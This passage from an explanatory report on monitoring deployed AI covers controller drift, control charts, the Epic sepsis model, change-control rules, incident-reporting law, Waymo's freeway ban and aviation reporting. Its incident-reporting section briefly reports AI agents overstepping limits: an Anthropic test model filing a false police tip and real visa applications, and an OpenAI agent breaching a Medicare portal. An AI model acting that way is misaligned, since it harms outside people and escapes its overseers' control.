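| Over 40 units | 5% | 10% | 0.035 |

The total is about 0.06, and by a common rule of thumb anything below 0.1 is a minor change. But very muddy water, where the controller has had the least training, has become twice as common, so the company needs a separate threshold for the conditions it worries about most.

Engineers can check outputs just as quickly by comparing each dose the controller proposes with the dose in the backup's table and seeing whether the gap is growing. A growing gap doesn't show whether the controller or the table is wrong, since the controller may have learned something about the river that the table leaves out.

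Only a comparison with true outcomes shows whether the system has become less accurate. Suppose a new factory upstream releases a colourless chemical that uses up chlorine. Muddiness, temperature and flow all look normal, so the controller sets its normal doses, which are now too low. Nirujan and colleagues add that a model can get worse while its computer's processor and memory use stay the same.

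The outcomes needed to check a system's predictions can take a long time to arrive. A water treatment plant can measure chlorine within minutes, but a laboratory needs about a day to grow bacteria from a sample, and a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome. If a doctor treats a patient after an alert and the patient never develops the illness, the alert looks false, even though the treatment may have prevented the illness.

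It may also be unclear which conditions an outcome occurred under. Herd and colleagues therefore split each result between the possible conditions according to their probability. If the plant's sensor data indicate an 80% chance that a storm has begun, a failure adds 0.8 to the count for storms and 0.2 to the count for fair weather. This updates the estimate for each condition as evidence arrives, even when the weather is uncertain.

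### A control chart for chlorine

Engineers use control charts to judge whether a measurement has really changed or is only varying as usual. Suppose the chlorine reading at the entrance to the contact tank averages 1.00 milligrams per litre, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The simplest chart has limits three standard deviations either side of the average, at 0.85 and 1.15, and an alarm sounds when a reading falls outside them. If the readings follow a normal distribution, 0.27% will do so by chance:

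105,000 × 0.0027 ≈ 280 false alarms a year

That is more than five a week, enough for staff to start ignoring them. The chart is also slow to detect a small, lasting change. If the average rises to 1.05, about 44 readings will pass before one crosses a limit.

A cumulative-sum chart adds up small deviations. If z is a reading's distance above the average in standard deviations, the chart keeps a running total S:

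new S = the larger of 0 and (old S + z − 0.5)

Readings of 1.07, 1.04, 1.06 and 1.05 are well inside the simple chart's limits, but they raise the total to 0.9, 1.2, 1.9 and 2.4. In normal operation, subtracting 0.5 each time pulls the total back towards zero. An alarm sounds when the total passes a chosen threshold, and a second total tracks low readings in the same way.

| Chart | False alarms a year | Readings to detect a rise to 1.05 | Readings to detect a jump to 1.25 |
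|---|---|---|---|
| Three-standard-deviation limits | About 280 | About 44 (3 hours 40 minutes) | 1 |
| Cumulative sum, alarm at 5 | About 225 | About 10 (50 minutes) | About 2 |
| Cumulative sum, alarm at 10 | About 1.5 | About 20 (1 hour 40 minutes) | About 3 |

The last chart nearly eliminates false alarms and detects the small rise in half the time the simple chart takes, but it is slower to detect a sudden jump. The company could run it alongside a simple chart with limits at 4.5 standard deviations, which would add less than one false alarm a year and would usually catch the jump at the first reading.

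These figures are calculated for independent readings, but readings taken five minutes apart on the same river are correlated. A muddy hour produces a run of similar values, which can set off far more false alarms than the table predicts. Engineers can reduce these false alarms by charting the difference between each reading and a forecast based on earlier readings. They should then test the chart on a year of past data and count the alarms.

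### Warning signs that come before harm

A chart works well for chlorine because there are many readings, but dangerous settings are too rare for that. If their rate doubled from one a year to two, the company might well see two in the next year. That would be weak evidence of a change, because a controller still averaging one a year would produce two or more in about one year out of four.

More frequent events can give an earlier warning. Suppose the controller proposes 50 settings a year that the limiter allows but that are within 10% of its upper or lower bound. The company can monitor these near-limit settings instead of the dangerous ones if the same causes make both more common.

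| | Dangerous settings | Near-limit settings |
|---|---|---|
| Change in yearly rate | 1 to 2 | 50 to 100 |
| Period of counting | 10 years | 3 months |
| Expected count without the change | 10 | 12.5 |
| Expected count with the change | 20 | 25 |
| Count that sets off an investigation | 16 | 20 |
| Chance of a false alarm | 5% | 3% |
| Chance of detecting the change | 84% | 87% |

Counting near-limit settings for three months gives about as much certainty as counting dangerous ones for ten years. Because storms bring many near-limit settings at once, the company should compare each quarter with the same season in earlier years. If 200 plants with the same controller pooled their records, a doubling of dangerous settings would show within about a month, but each company would have to agree to report them.

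A warning sign is useful only while it predicts the harm. Suppose the company pays its supplier a bonus for reducing near-limit settings, and the supplier retrains the controller to stay just outside the 10% band. The count falls from 50 a year to five. Frozen sensors still cause one dangerous setting a year, so the controller is no safer, and the company has lost its early warning. According to Rao and colleagues, participants in the NIST workshops raised this danger as Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it as a target.

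The company should therefore avoid basing anyone's pay on this count. After each update, it can also run the old and new controllers through the same simulated storms and count the near-limit and dangerous settings each one produces. If near-limit settings fall sharply but dangerous ones don't, the old threshold is no longer useful.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented case of monitoring after deployment involves a model that American hospitals use to score each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

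In June 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an outside check of the model, covering 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). The usual measure of such a model is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it scores a randomly chosen patient with the illness higher than one without it. Guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the model raised alerts on nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis.

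The researchers attributed this to Epic having trained the model to predict sepsis at the time doctors recognised it. Such a model can learn from signs that doctors already suspect sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics, and then alert them to something they already know. The fault was present from the start rather than caused by drift, but no published evaluation exposed it for three years.

Drift also affected the model's alerts when COVID-19 changed the mix of patients. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after the disease arrived. Daily alerts rose by more than 40%, although the hospitals had about a third fewer patients. The rise shows how quickly a change in patients can overload the staff who answer the alerts. It doesn't prove that the model had become less accurate, because COVID-19 can resemble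 sepsis and the remaining patients were probably sicker.

In November 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can train on their own patient data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems.

| Health system | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
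|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and at most 14% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis. But if Michigan had used Emory's alert threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. Each hospital has to set its own threshold and check it again when its patient population changes.

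A model's measured performance also depends on whether evaluators assess it per patient or per prediction. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated a sepsis model on 31,951 stays in one group of hospitals near Boston. The AUC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score. It fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one, when they judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours.

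Many hospitals mute alerts for some hours after each one to spare staff from repeated alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing, probably because early false alerts had caused later true ones to be muted. They tested the general version of the model, and local training would probably have improved it. Even so, a hospital that monitored only the first measure would think its alerts were far more useful than its nurses found them.

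A review of 22 outside studies put the average AUC of Epic's sepsis model at 0.65. An Epic spokesperson replied in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that most of those studies tested first-generation models. The reply is fair, but hospitals can keep using a model after its faults are published. Wong and colleagues report that, by Epic's own count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

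### How often anyone checks

*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reports that three of the 1,357 cleared devices had been tested on patient outcomes. The others may still help patients, but their makers have mostly shown that the software resembles an earlier product or reads images accurately.

*PROACTIVE-AI* summarises recall data from *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025), in which devices without reported clinical validation were recalled more often, and their recalls were larger. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* also linked missing clinical studies to a higher risk of recall, and found that few devices were formally withdrawn from the market.

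These are associations, and companies that run clinical studies may be more careful in other ways. Recalls also count only the faults that somebody noticed, so a faulty device that nobody monitors may never be recalled. The true difference in faults between validated and unvalidated devices could therefore be larger or smaller than the difference in recalls.

Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in January 2025 that 61% of American hospitals using predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had tested them for bias. In a federal survey covering 2024, about four in five such hospitals reported some evaluation or monitoring after installation. These figures are self-reported and don't show how often hospitals checked their models or whether they acted on the results. There appear to be no comparable figures for water or electricity companies.

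Cost is one reason for the gaps. Participants in the NIST workshops told Rao and colleagues that thorough monitoring is expensive, that customers may not pay for it and that qualified staff are hard to hire. A water company with one engineer would do better to track four measurements and act on them than to buy a dashboard that shows forty.

### Changes approved in advance

Monitoring often leads to an update, and each update weakens the earlier test evidence. If every retraining needed a new approval, suppliers might leave a worsening model in place to avoid the paperwork. In December 2022 the US Congress addressed this problem for medical devices by authorising predetermined change control plans. The maker submits a plan listing future changes along with the device, and if the FDA approves both, the maker can later make those changes without a new application.

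The FDA's guidance of December 2024 asks for three parts:

- a description of each planned change, such as retraining stroke software on images from a new scanner;
- a protocol for making it, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how the update will reach users;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

The device must keep its intended use. If a new version fails the tests in the protocol, the maker cannot release it under the plan.

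A plan for the water controller might let the supplier retrain it every three months on new river data. Each version would have to handle 300 new simulated storms without proposing a dangerous setting, which supports a claim that it mishandles at most 1% of such storms. It would then run in shadow mode before a few plants installed it. Suppose a new version has a fault that produces one dangerous setting per plant each month. If all 200 plants installed it together, their limiters would have to block about 200 dangerous settings in the first month. If five plants installed it two weeks before the other 195, there would be a 90% chance of seeing at least one dangerous setting in that time.

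Plans of this kind can allow a slow decline in performance. If each version may be up to one percentage point less accurate than the one before, ten updates could take a model from 95% to 85% accuracy without breaking the rule. The tests should therefore compare each new version with the one the regulator originally approved.

### Bank guidance on models

In 2011, two American bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the OCC, issued guidance on this subject, known as SR 11-7. It advised banks to have independent experts challenge each model, to compare predictions with actual outcomes, and to review every model at least once a year.

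The agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the main ideas. Under the revised guidance, banks should monitor whether a model still works as products, customers and markets change, and consider adjusting or rebuilding it if its errors persistently exceed the bank's own thresholds. They should also look at risk across all their models together, since several may rely on the same data or assumptions.

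The new text is looser in other ways. It sets no yearly interval for reviews and leaves their timing to the bank. This has a practical justification, because a yearly review of a minor model uses experts who could be examining an important one. The text is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it states that supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law.

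A more serious weakness is that the guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing fast, which are also reasons to monitor them closely. Banks must use their general risk management for these systems until the agencies produce something more specific. In April, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced a plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and AI agents.

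### When the supplier changes the model

The revised bank guidance also covers models that a bank buys. A supplier may keep its code and data secret, but the Federal Reserve still expects the bank to learn how the model was designed and to check its results in use. This is harder when the supplier hosts the model and can replace it at short notice. Participants in the NIST workshops described trying to keep up with rapid releases and to confirm that they could monitor each new feature before it went live.

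An operator can protect itself partly by contract, requiring a fixed version, notice before any change, and a period in which both versions are available. It can also test for unannounced changes. Suppose the water company asks its control-room assistant the same 200 questions every night, and the assistant usually gets 190 right, give or take about three. If the score drops to 176 one night, the model or another part of the system has almost certainly changed. A drop to 188 could be normal variation, and the test can't detect a change in anything the questions don't cover.

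If a controller runs on the plant's own computers, the company can check whether the software has been altered by comparing its digital fingerprint, which changes if even one character does. This is a good reason to keep the dosing model on site.

### Which changes should reopen approval

The simplest test is whether a change makes any claim in the safety case doubtful.

| Change at the water plant | Response |
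|---|---|
| Retraining within the approved plan | Run the plan's tests and keep the approval |
| A new type of muddiness sensor | Repeat the tests that depend on the sensor |
| New limiter bounds, or a larger dose change allowed to the controller | Reopen approval |
| A new factory upstream, or storms muddier than 80 units | Reopen the claims about the river |
| An unannounced change to the controller | Switch to the backup until the new version passes its tests |

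Security fixes are the hardest case, because attackers may use a flaw before the company finishes testing the repair. The company could prepare tests that run in a few hours on the copy of the plant, and let the backup set the dose until the tests finish.

The EU AI Act uses a similar test. An assessment is reopened by a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the maker did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the maker set out in advance do not count, so European makers have an option similar to the FDA's plans.

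Article 72 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to set up and document a post-market monitoring system in proportion to the risks. The monitoring system must actively collect and analyse data on the AI system's performance throughout its life, so that the provider can tell whether the AI system still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the analysis must include how it interacts with other AI systems. The provider must also write a monitoring plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. The requirements that this monitoring is meant to check do not apply yet.

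Article 72 places the duty on the supplier, but most of the useful data is at the plant. Operators have a separate duty under Article 26 to monitor the system according to the supplier's instructions. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must promptly tell the supplier and the market surveillance authority, and suspend its use. The article sets no numerical threshold for this. The supplier and the water company could both see near-limit settings become more common and decide each month that the controller did not yet present such a risk. The company should therefore put its own thresholds in the contract, and a regulator could make them a condition of approval.

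## Reporting incidents and taking systems out of service

Once the water company has set its thresholds, staff know when to switch off the learned controller, but they also need to know whom to tell, how to find the cause and when to switch the controller back on. Suppose a storm muddies the river at 2 a.m. and the controller fails to raise the chlorine dose. The analyser at the entrance to the contact tank detects too little chlorine, and the outlet valve closes in time. No underdosed water reaches the town, so this is a near miss, but the storage tank will be empty in six hours.

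### From the alarm to the cause

Staff first have to work out whether the AI controller was involved. A low dose could also come from a blocked pump, so they compare the dose the controller proposed, the dose the limiter passed and the dose the pump delivered. If the proposed dose was already too low, the controller was involved, even if a faulty sensor gave it bad data. Until they know, staff should treat the controller as a possible cause.

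They can make the process safe before they have the answer. They switch dosing to the backup, flush the contact tank, and test a sample by hand before reopening the outlet. Flushing takes about half an hour at normal flow. If the river is too muddy for the backup, the outlet stays closed and the company has to warn the town early.

The next task is to preserve evidence, which staff can easily destroy in their hurry to repair the fault. Before anyone restarts or updates the controller, someone should copy its logs, the model file, the sensor readings and the limiter's bounds. Operators should write down what they saw before they compare notes. If the supplier hosts the model, the company has to ask the supplier that night to keep the version that failed. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider must inform the authorities before changing the system in ways that could affect a later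 study of the causes.

The company should then notify those who can still prevent harm, including the health authority and the supplier, which can warn other plants in the path of the same storm. Formal reports can follow within their legal deadlines.

Investigators can replay the recorded inputs through the preserved controller on the copy of the plant. If the controller outputs the same low dose, they change one input at a time. If correcting the muddiness reading produces a correct dose, the sensor is the likely cause. Investigators also need to ask why the limiter let the low dose through, because an inquiry that stopped at "the model made an error" would leave the limiter's bounds unchanged.

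American agencies published a similar procedure in October 2026 for developers who train and test advanced AI agents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) lists its main steps, including keeping tamper-resistant logs, reconstructing what the agents did, analysing root causes and strengthening controls before the system resumes. All of these steps would suit a water plant, although the practices are voluntary and were not written for one.

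### What the law requires people to report

Reporting duties differ most in what triggers them.

| Scheme | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | Not routinely |
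| US Standing General Order (self-driving vehicles) | Crashes, including any with a death, hospital treatment, an inflated airbag or a struck pedestrian | 5 days; monthly for lesser crashes with over $1,000 of damage | Federal road-safety regulator | Yes, with some details withheld |
| UN Regulation 185 (self-driving vehicles) | Safety-critical occurrences, plus regular data on performance | Prompt reports, then periodic ones | Approval authority | Not routinely |
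| US medical-device reports | Death or serious injury the device may have caused, or a malfunction likely to cause one if it recurred | 30 days for makers; 5 working days if urgent action is needed | Food and Drug Administration | Yes, in a searchable database |
| California's SB 53 (most capable AI models) | "Critical safety incidents", narrowly defined | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | State emergency office | Anonymised summaries |

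The plant's near miss would not count as a serious incident under Article 73, because nobody was hurt and a closure that ends within hours is not irreversible. Draft guidance that the European Commission published in September 2025 extends the duty to indirect harm, such as a doctor giving the wrong treatment because of faulty software, but some harm must still have occurred. High-risk systems come under the Act only from December 2027, so suppliers have little experience of these reports. A European water company may also have duties under the NIS 2 Directive on cybersecurity, which requires a first warning within 24 hours of a significant incident.

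The American medical-device rule is the best model in the table for learning from near misses, because it requires manufacturers to report a dangerous malfunction even if it has injured no one. The Standing General Order, as amended in June 2025, covers only crashes, so it does not require a report when a driverless car enters a closed road at speed but hits nothing.

A short reporting deadline is also less useful than it seems if it starts when the company becomes aware of the incident. According to Hoefer, an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. Most of the delay came before the company knew, so even a 24-hour deadline would have saved only days. By contrast, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI knew for a month that one of its agents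 had breached an Australian Medicare statistics portal before it told the government. A deadline would have helped there, but the law would also have to require companies to look for incidents they don't yet know about.

Fischer and Presta add that, from the start of 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours. They say both states will use essentially the same definition as California, and that no AI breakout so far has clearly met it.

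### The White House demand of October 2026

On 9 October 2026, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, declared that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. They called the process "not optional" in their statement, which *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) published in full. The immediate cause was Anthropic's disclosure that a test model had submitted 20 visa applications through a real government website.

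This was a statement, not an executive order or regulation, though officials called it a mandate. It set no penalties or deadline in hours and did not define an incident. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force held its first formal meeting six days later and discussed no new laws or rules. One of its leaders, Emil Michael, still had to build the reporting system. Developers may well comply anyway after that summer's export controls on Anthropic's models.

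The demand applies to AI companies, not to the operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and water companies, that use their products. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 12 November the task force discussed how these operators could report attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences. The 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks was due to expire the next month.

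### How Waymo lost its freeways

A regulator that waits for injuries learns about some dangers too late. California's treatment of Waymo in 2026 shows how it can act earlier.

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* reports that on 11 April 2026 one of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into a planned construction zone, and that five more such events followed on 19 April. The company's safety committee began reviewing the events the next day. The American Bazaar (2026) reports that the committee restricted freeway driving in Phoenix.

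Similar events then occurred around San Francisco. In May, a passenger wrote that his car had driven through cones and sped past construction trucks with police behind it (quoted in SFist, 2026). Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide. In June it recalled 3,871 robotaxis because, according to its recall notice, they sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. *Waymo Calls Robotaxis Off Freeways Due to Construction Zone Entries* (2026) reports at least 13 construction zone entries in two cities within a month.

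It was the sixth recall of Waymo's robotaxis. Earlier ones dealt with flooded roads, stopped school buses, and collisions with gates and utility poles, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* A recall can be just a software correction, as with medical devices.

Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. An officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) declared Waymo's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". It barred them under both of the company's driverless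 permits, one for carrying passengers and one for testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026)).

The order became public on 17 November. It applied only in California, but Waymo also stopped driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The company kept serving city streets and testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

### Whether California was right

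The DMV argued mainly that the first remedy had failed. Waymo had paused, changed its software and returned, and its cars still entered closed roads. Because the agency was judging whether the cars could handle the conditions its permits covered, it did not need to show that anyone had been hurt.

Waymo replied that the Route 101 entries caused no injuries or collisions, and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". It could also point to its good crash record. Some passengers who lose a robotaxi ride will travel with a human driver instead, so if Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on freeways as well, the restriction could cause more crashes than it prevents.

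The crash record is weak evidence on this point, because almost all of it comes from Waymo's driving on city streets. The lack of injuries is not very reassuring either. Even if none of the 16 entries (13 in spring and three in November) hurt anyone, the exact version of the rule of three gives an upper bound of 17% on the chance that an entry injures someone, which would be far too high a risk for a road crew. That bound also assumes the entries were independent, but five happened in one city on one day and three in the same closure.

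California therefore had good grounds to act. Entering a construction zone is a useful precursor because a worker's death would begin the same way, and the failed remedy suggests that Waymo had not fully understood the cause. The restriction was also narrow and did not affect the company's main business on city streets. The DMV was less clear about how the restriction would end. Waymo must show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, but the agency has given no timetable, and there is no published figure for how reliable the cars must be.

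### When to withdraw a system and when to let it return

An operator should take a system out of service if a dangerous failure has no known cause, if a fault returns after a repair, or if conditions move outside the range the safety case covers. It should also do this if a safeguard has failed, even if the AI is working well. The water company can withdraw its controller easily because the backup can dose in most weather. A hospital that has closed its manual service would find this much harder, and might keep using a doubtful system because it has no alternative.

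Before the system returns, the company should be able to meet five conditions:

- Investigators can reproduce the failure and explain it.
- The repaired version handles the original case and new variants that its developers have not seen.
- Engineers have corrected every claim in the safety case that the incident disproved.
- The company has set the event that would trigger another withdrawal.
- Someone who does not answer for production targets has approved the return.

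The second condition needs a numerical threshold. Suppose a robotaxi used to enter one in every 100 road closures it encountered. If the new software passes 300 closures without an error, the company can claim only that the software errs at most once in 100, which is no better than before. To claim a tenfold improvement, the company would need about 3,000 closures without an error. It can collect that evidence with specialists behind the wheel, which reduces the risk to road crews, and add to it with simulated closures.

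The return to service should also be gradual. The water company could restart the controller in shadow mode, then let it dose in fair weather, and finally during storms.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

Most near misses leave no public video. Often only the person who made the mistake knows about the near miss, so regulators depend on that person's willingness to report it.

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had misunderstood when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

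The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but many pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the collection of reports in 1976. Its staff remove names and other identifying details before sharing the findings. If a pilot files within ten days, the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation, but not for crimes or accidents. NASA now receives about 100,000 reports a year.

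Suppose a pilot who flies at the wrong height has a 2% chance of being caught. Under a punitive scheme, confessing raises the chance of punishment from 2% to 100%. Under NASA's scheme, reporting the mistake protects the pilot if someone else reports it too.

In 2001 Denmark made air traffic controllers' incident reports confidential and exempted those who reported from punishment. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by an international working group on flight safety, records that the air traffic service received 980 reports in the following year, compared with 15 the year before. Immunity was probably not the only cause, since the law also made reporting compulsory and punished people who failed to report. But if reporting had been compulsory without immunity, controllers would have had a reason to hide incidents that nobody else had seen.

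### What makes AI harder

The cause of an AI incident can be hard to identify. A pilot usually knows that the aircraft was at the wrong height, but an operator at a water plant may see only a low chemical dose and never learn whether the model, a sensor or an update caused it. Attribution is harder still when an AI agent breaks into another company's computers, because the victim may not know whose agent it was. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy research group GovAI, recommends more reliable ways to trace agents to their developers.

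Trade secrecy limits what a report can contain. Other plants would want to know the model's version, its inputs and perhaps the gap in its training data, details the supplier may regard as confidential. The operator's contract might forbid sharing them. A neutral body could receive the full details and publish only the lesson, as NASA does.

Liability is a bigger obstacle. Hoefer points out that a candid report may record what engineers knew and which safeguards fell short, information that would be valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor. The US government is adding to this obstacle by embracing legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, as Eastland (2026) describes in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. The task force has warned that it will not tolerate delayed notification. This might produce faster reports of incidents that outsiders would discover anyway,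 but it gives companies less reason to volunteer incidents that outsiders would not discover.

GovAI proposes that governments pilot safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly. A reasonable objection is that a company could use one to escape responsibility for a known defect. The aviation scheme's waiver excludes accidents and deliberate violations. An AI scheme could likewise protect a company that reports a near miss, but not shield it from responsibility for actual harm or for a false report like the one Cruise filed after its car dragged a pedestrian.

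Shared suppliers make it hard to keep incident reports anonymous. If three companies make all the chlorine controllers in a country, readers may recognise the supplier from a description of the fault. A small water company that depends on the supplier for repairs may not want to be known as the one that complained. But shared suppliers also make reports more valuable, because one plant's report of a near miss could protect 199 others. The regulator could require the supplier to warn every customer within a day of confirming a dangerous fault, without naming the plant that found it.

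### Why counts need a denominator

Aviation incident reports in Denmark rose 65-fold after the country changed its law, but flying there did not become 65 times more dangerous. The number of reports depends on how often things go wrong, how much the system operates and how willing people are to report. A hypothetical comparison of two water companies shows how misleading that number can be.

| | Company A | Company B |
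|---|---|---|
| Near misses reported in a year | 40 | 8 |
| Plants | 100 | 10 |
| Reports per plant | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Share of near misses that staff report | 80% | 20% |
| Actual near misses per plant | 0.5 | 4 |

Company A files five times as many reports as Company B, but near misses are eight times as common at each of Company B's plants. A regulator that ranked the companies by number of reports would investigate Company A instead of Company B and discourage both from reporting.

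An incident rate also needs a denominator that fits the danger. California's self-driving companies drove more than nine million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to a paper for the State Assembly. Mileage suits collisions, but a car can drive hundreds of miles without meeting a closed road. For Waymo's entries, the useful figure would be the number of closures its cars approached. Thirteen entries would be a rate of 1% if the cars had approached 1,300 closures, but 0.01% if they had approached 130,000. Without that figure, nobody outside the company can tell whether its summer software changes made an entry less likely, because the cars may have met fewer closures after the gradual return.

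The share of near misses that people report is usually unknown, but automatic records can help estimate it. If the limiter's log shows ten blocked doses and staff reported four, they are reporting about 40% of that kind of event. Regulators could ask for both numbers, along with the number of storms each controller handled.
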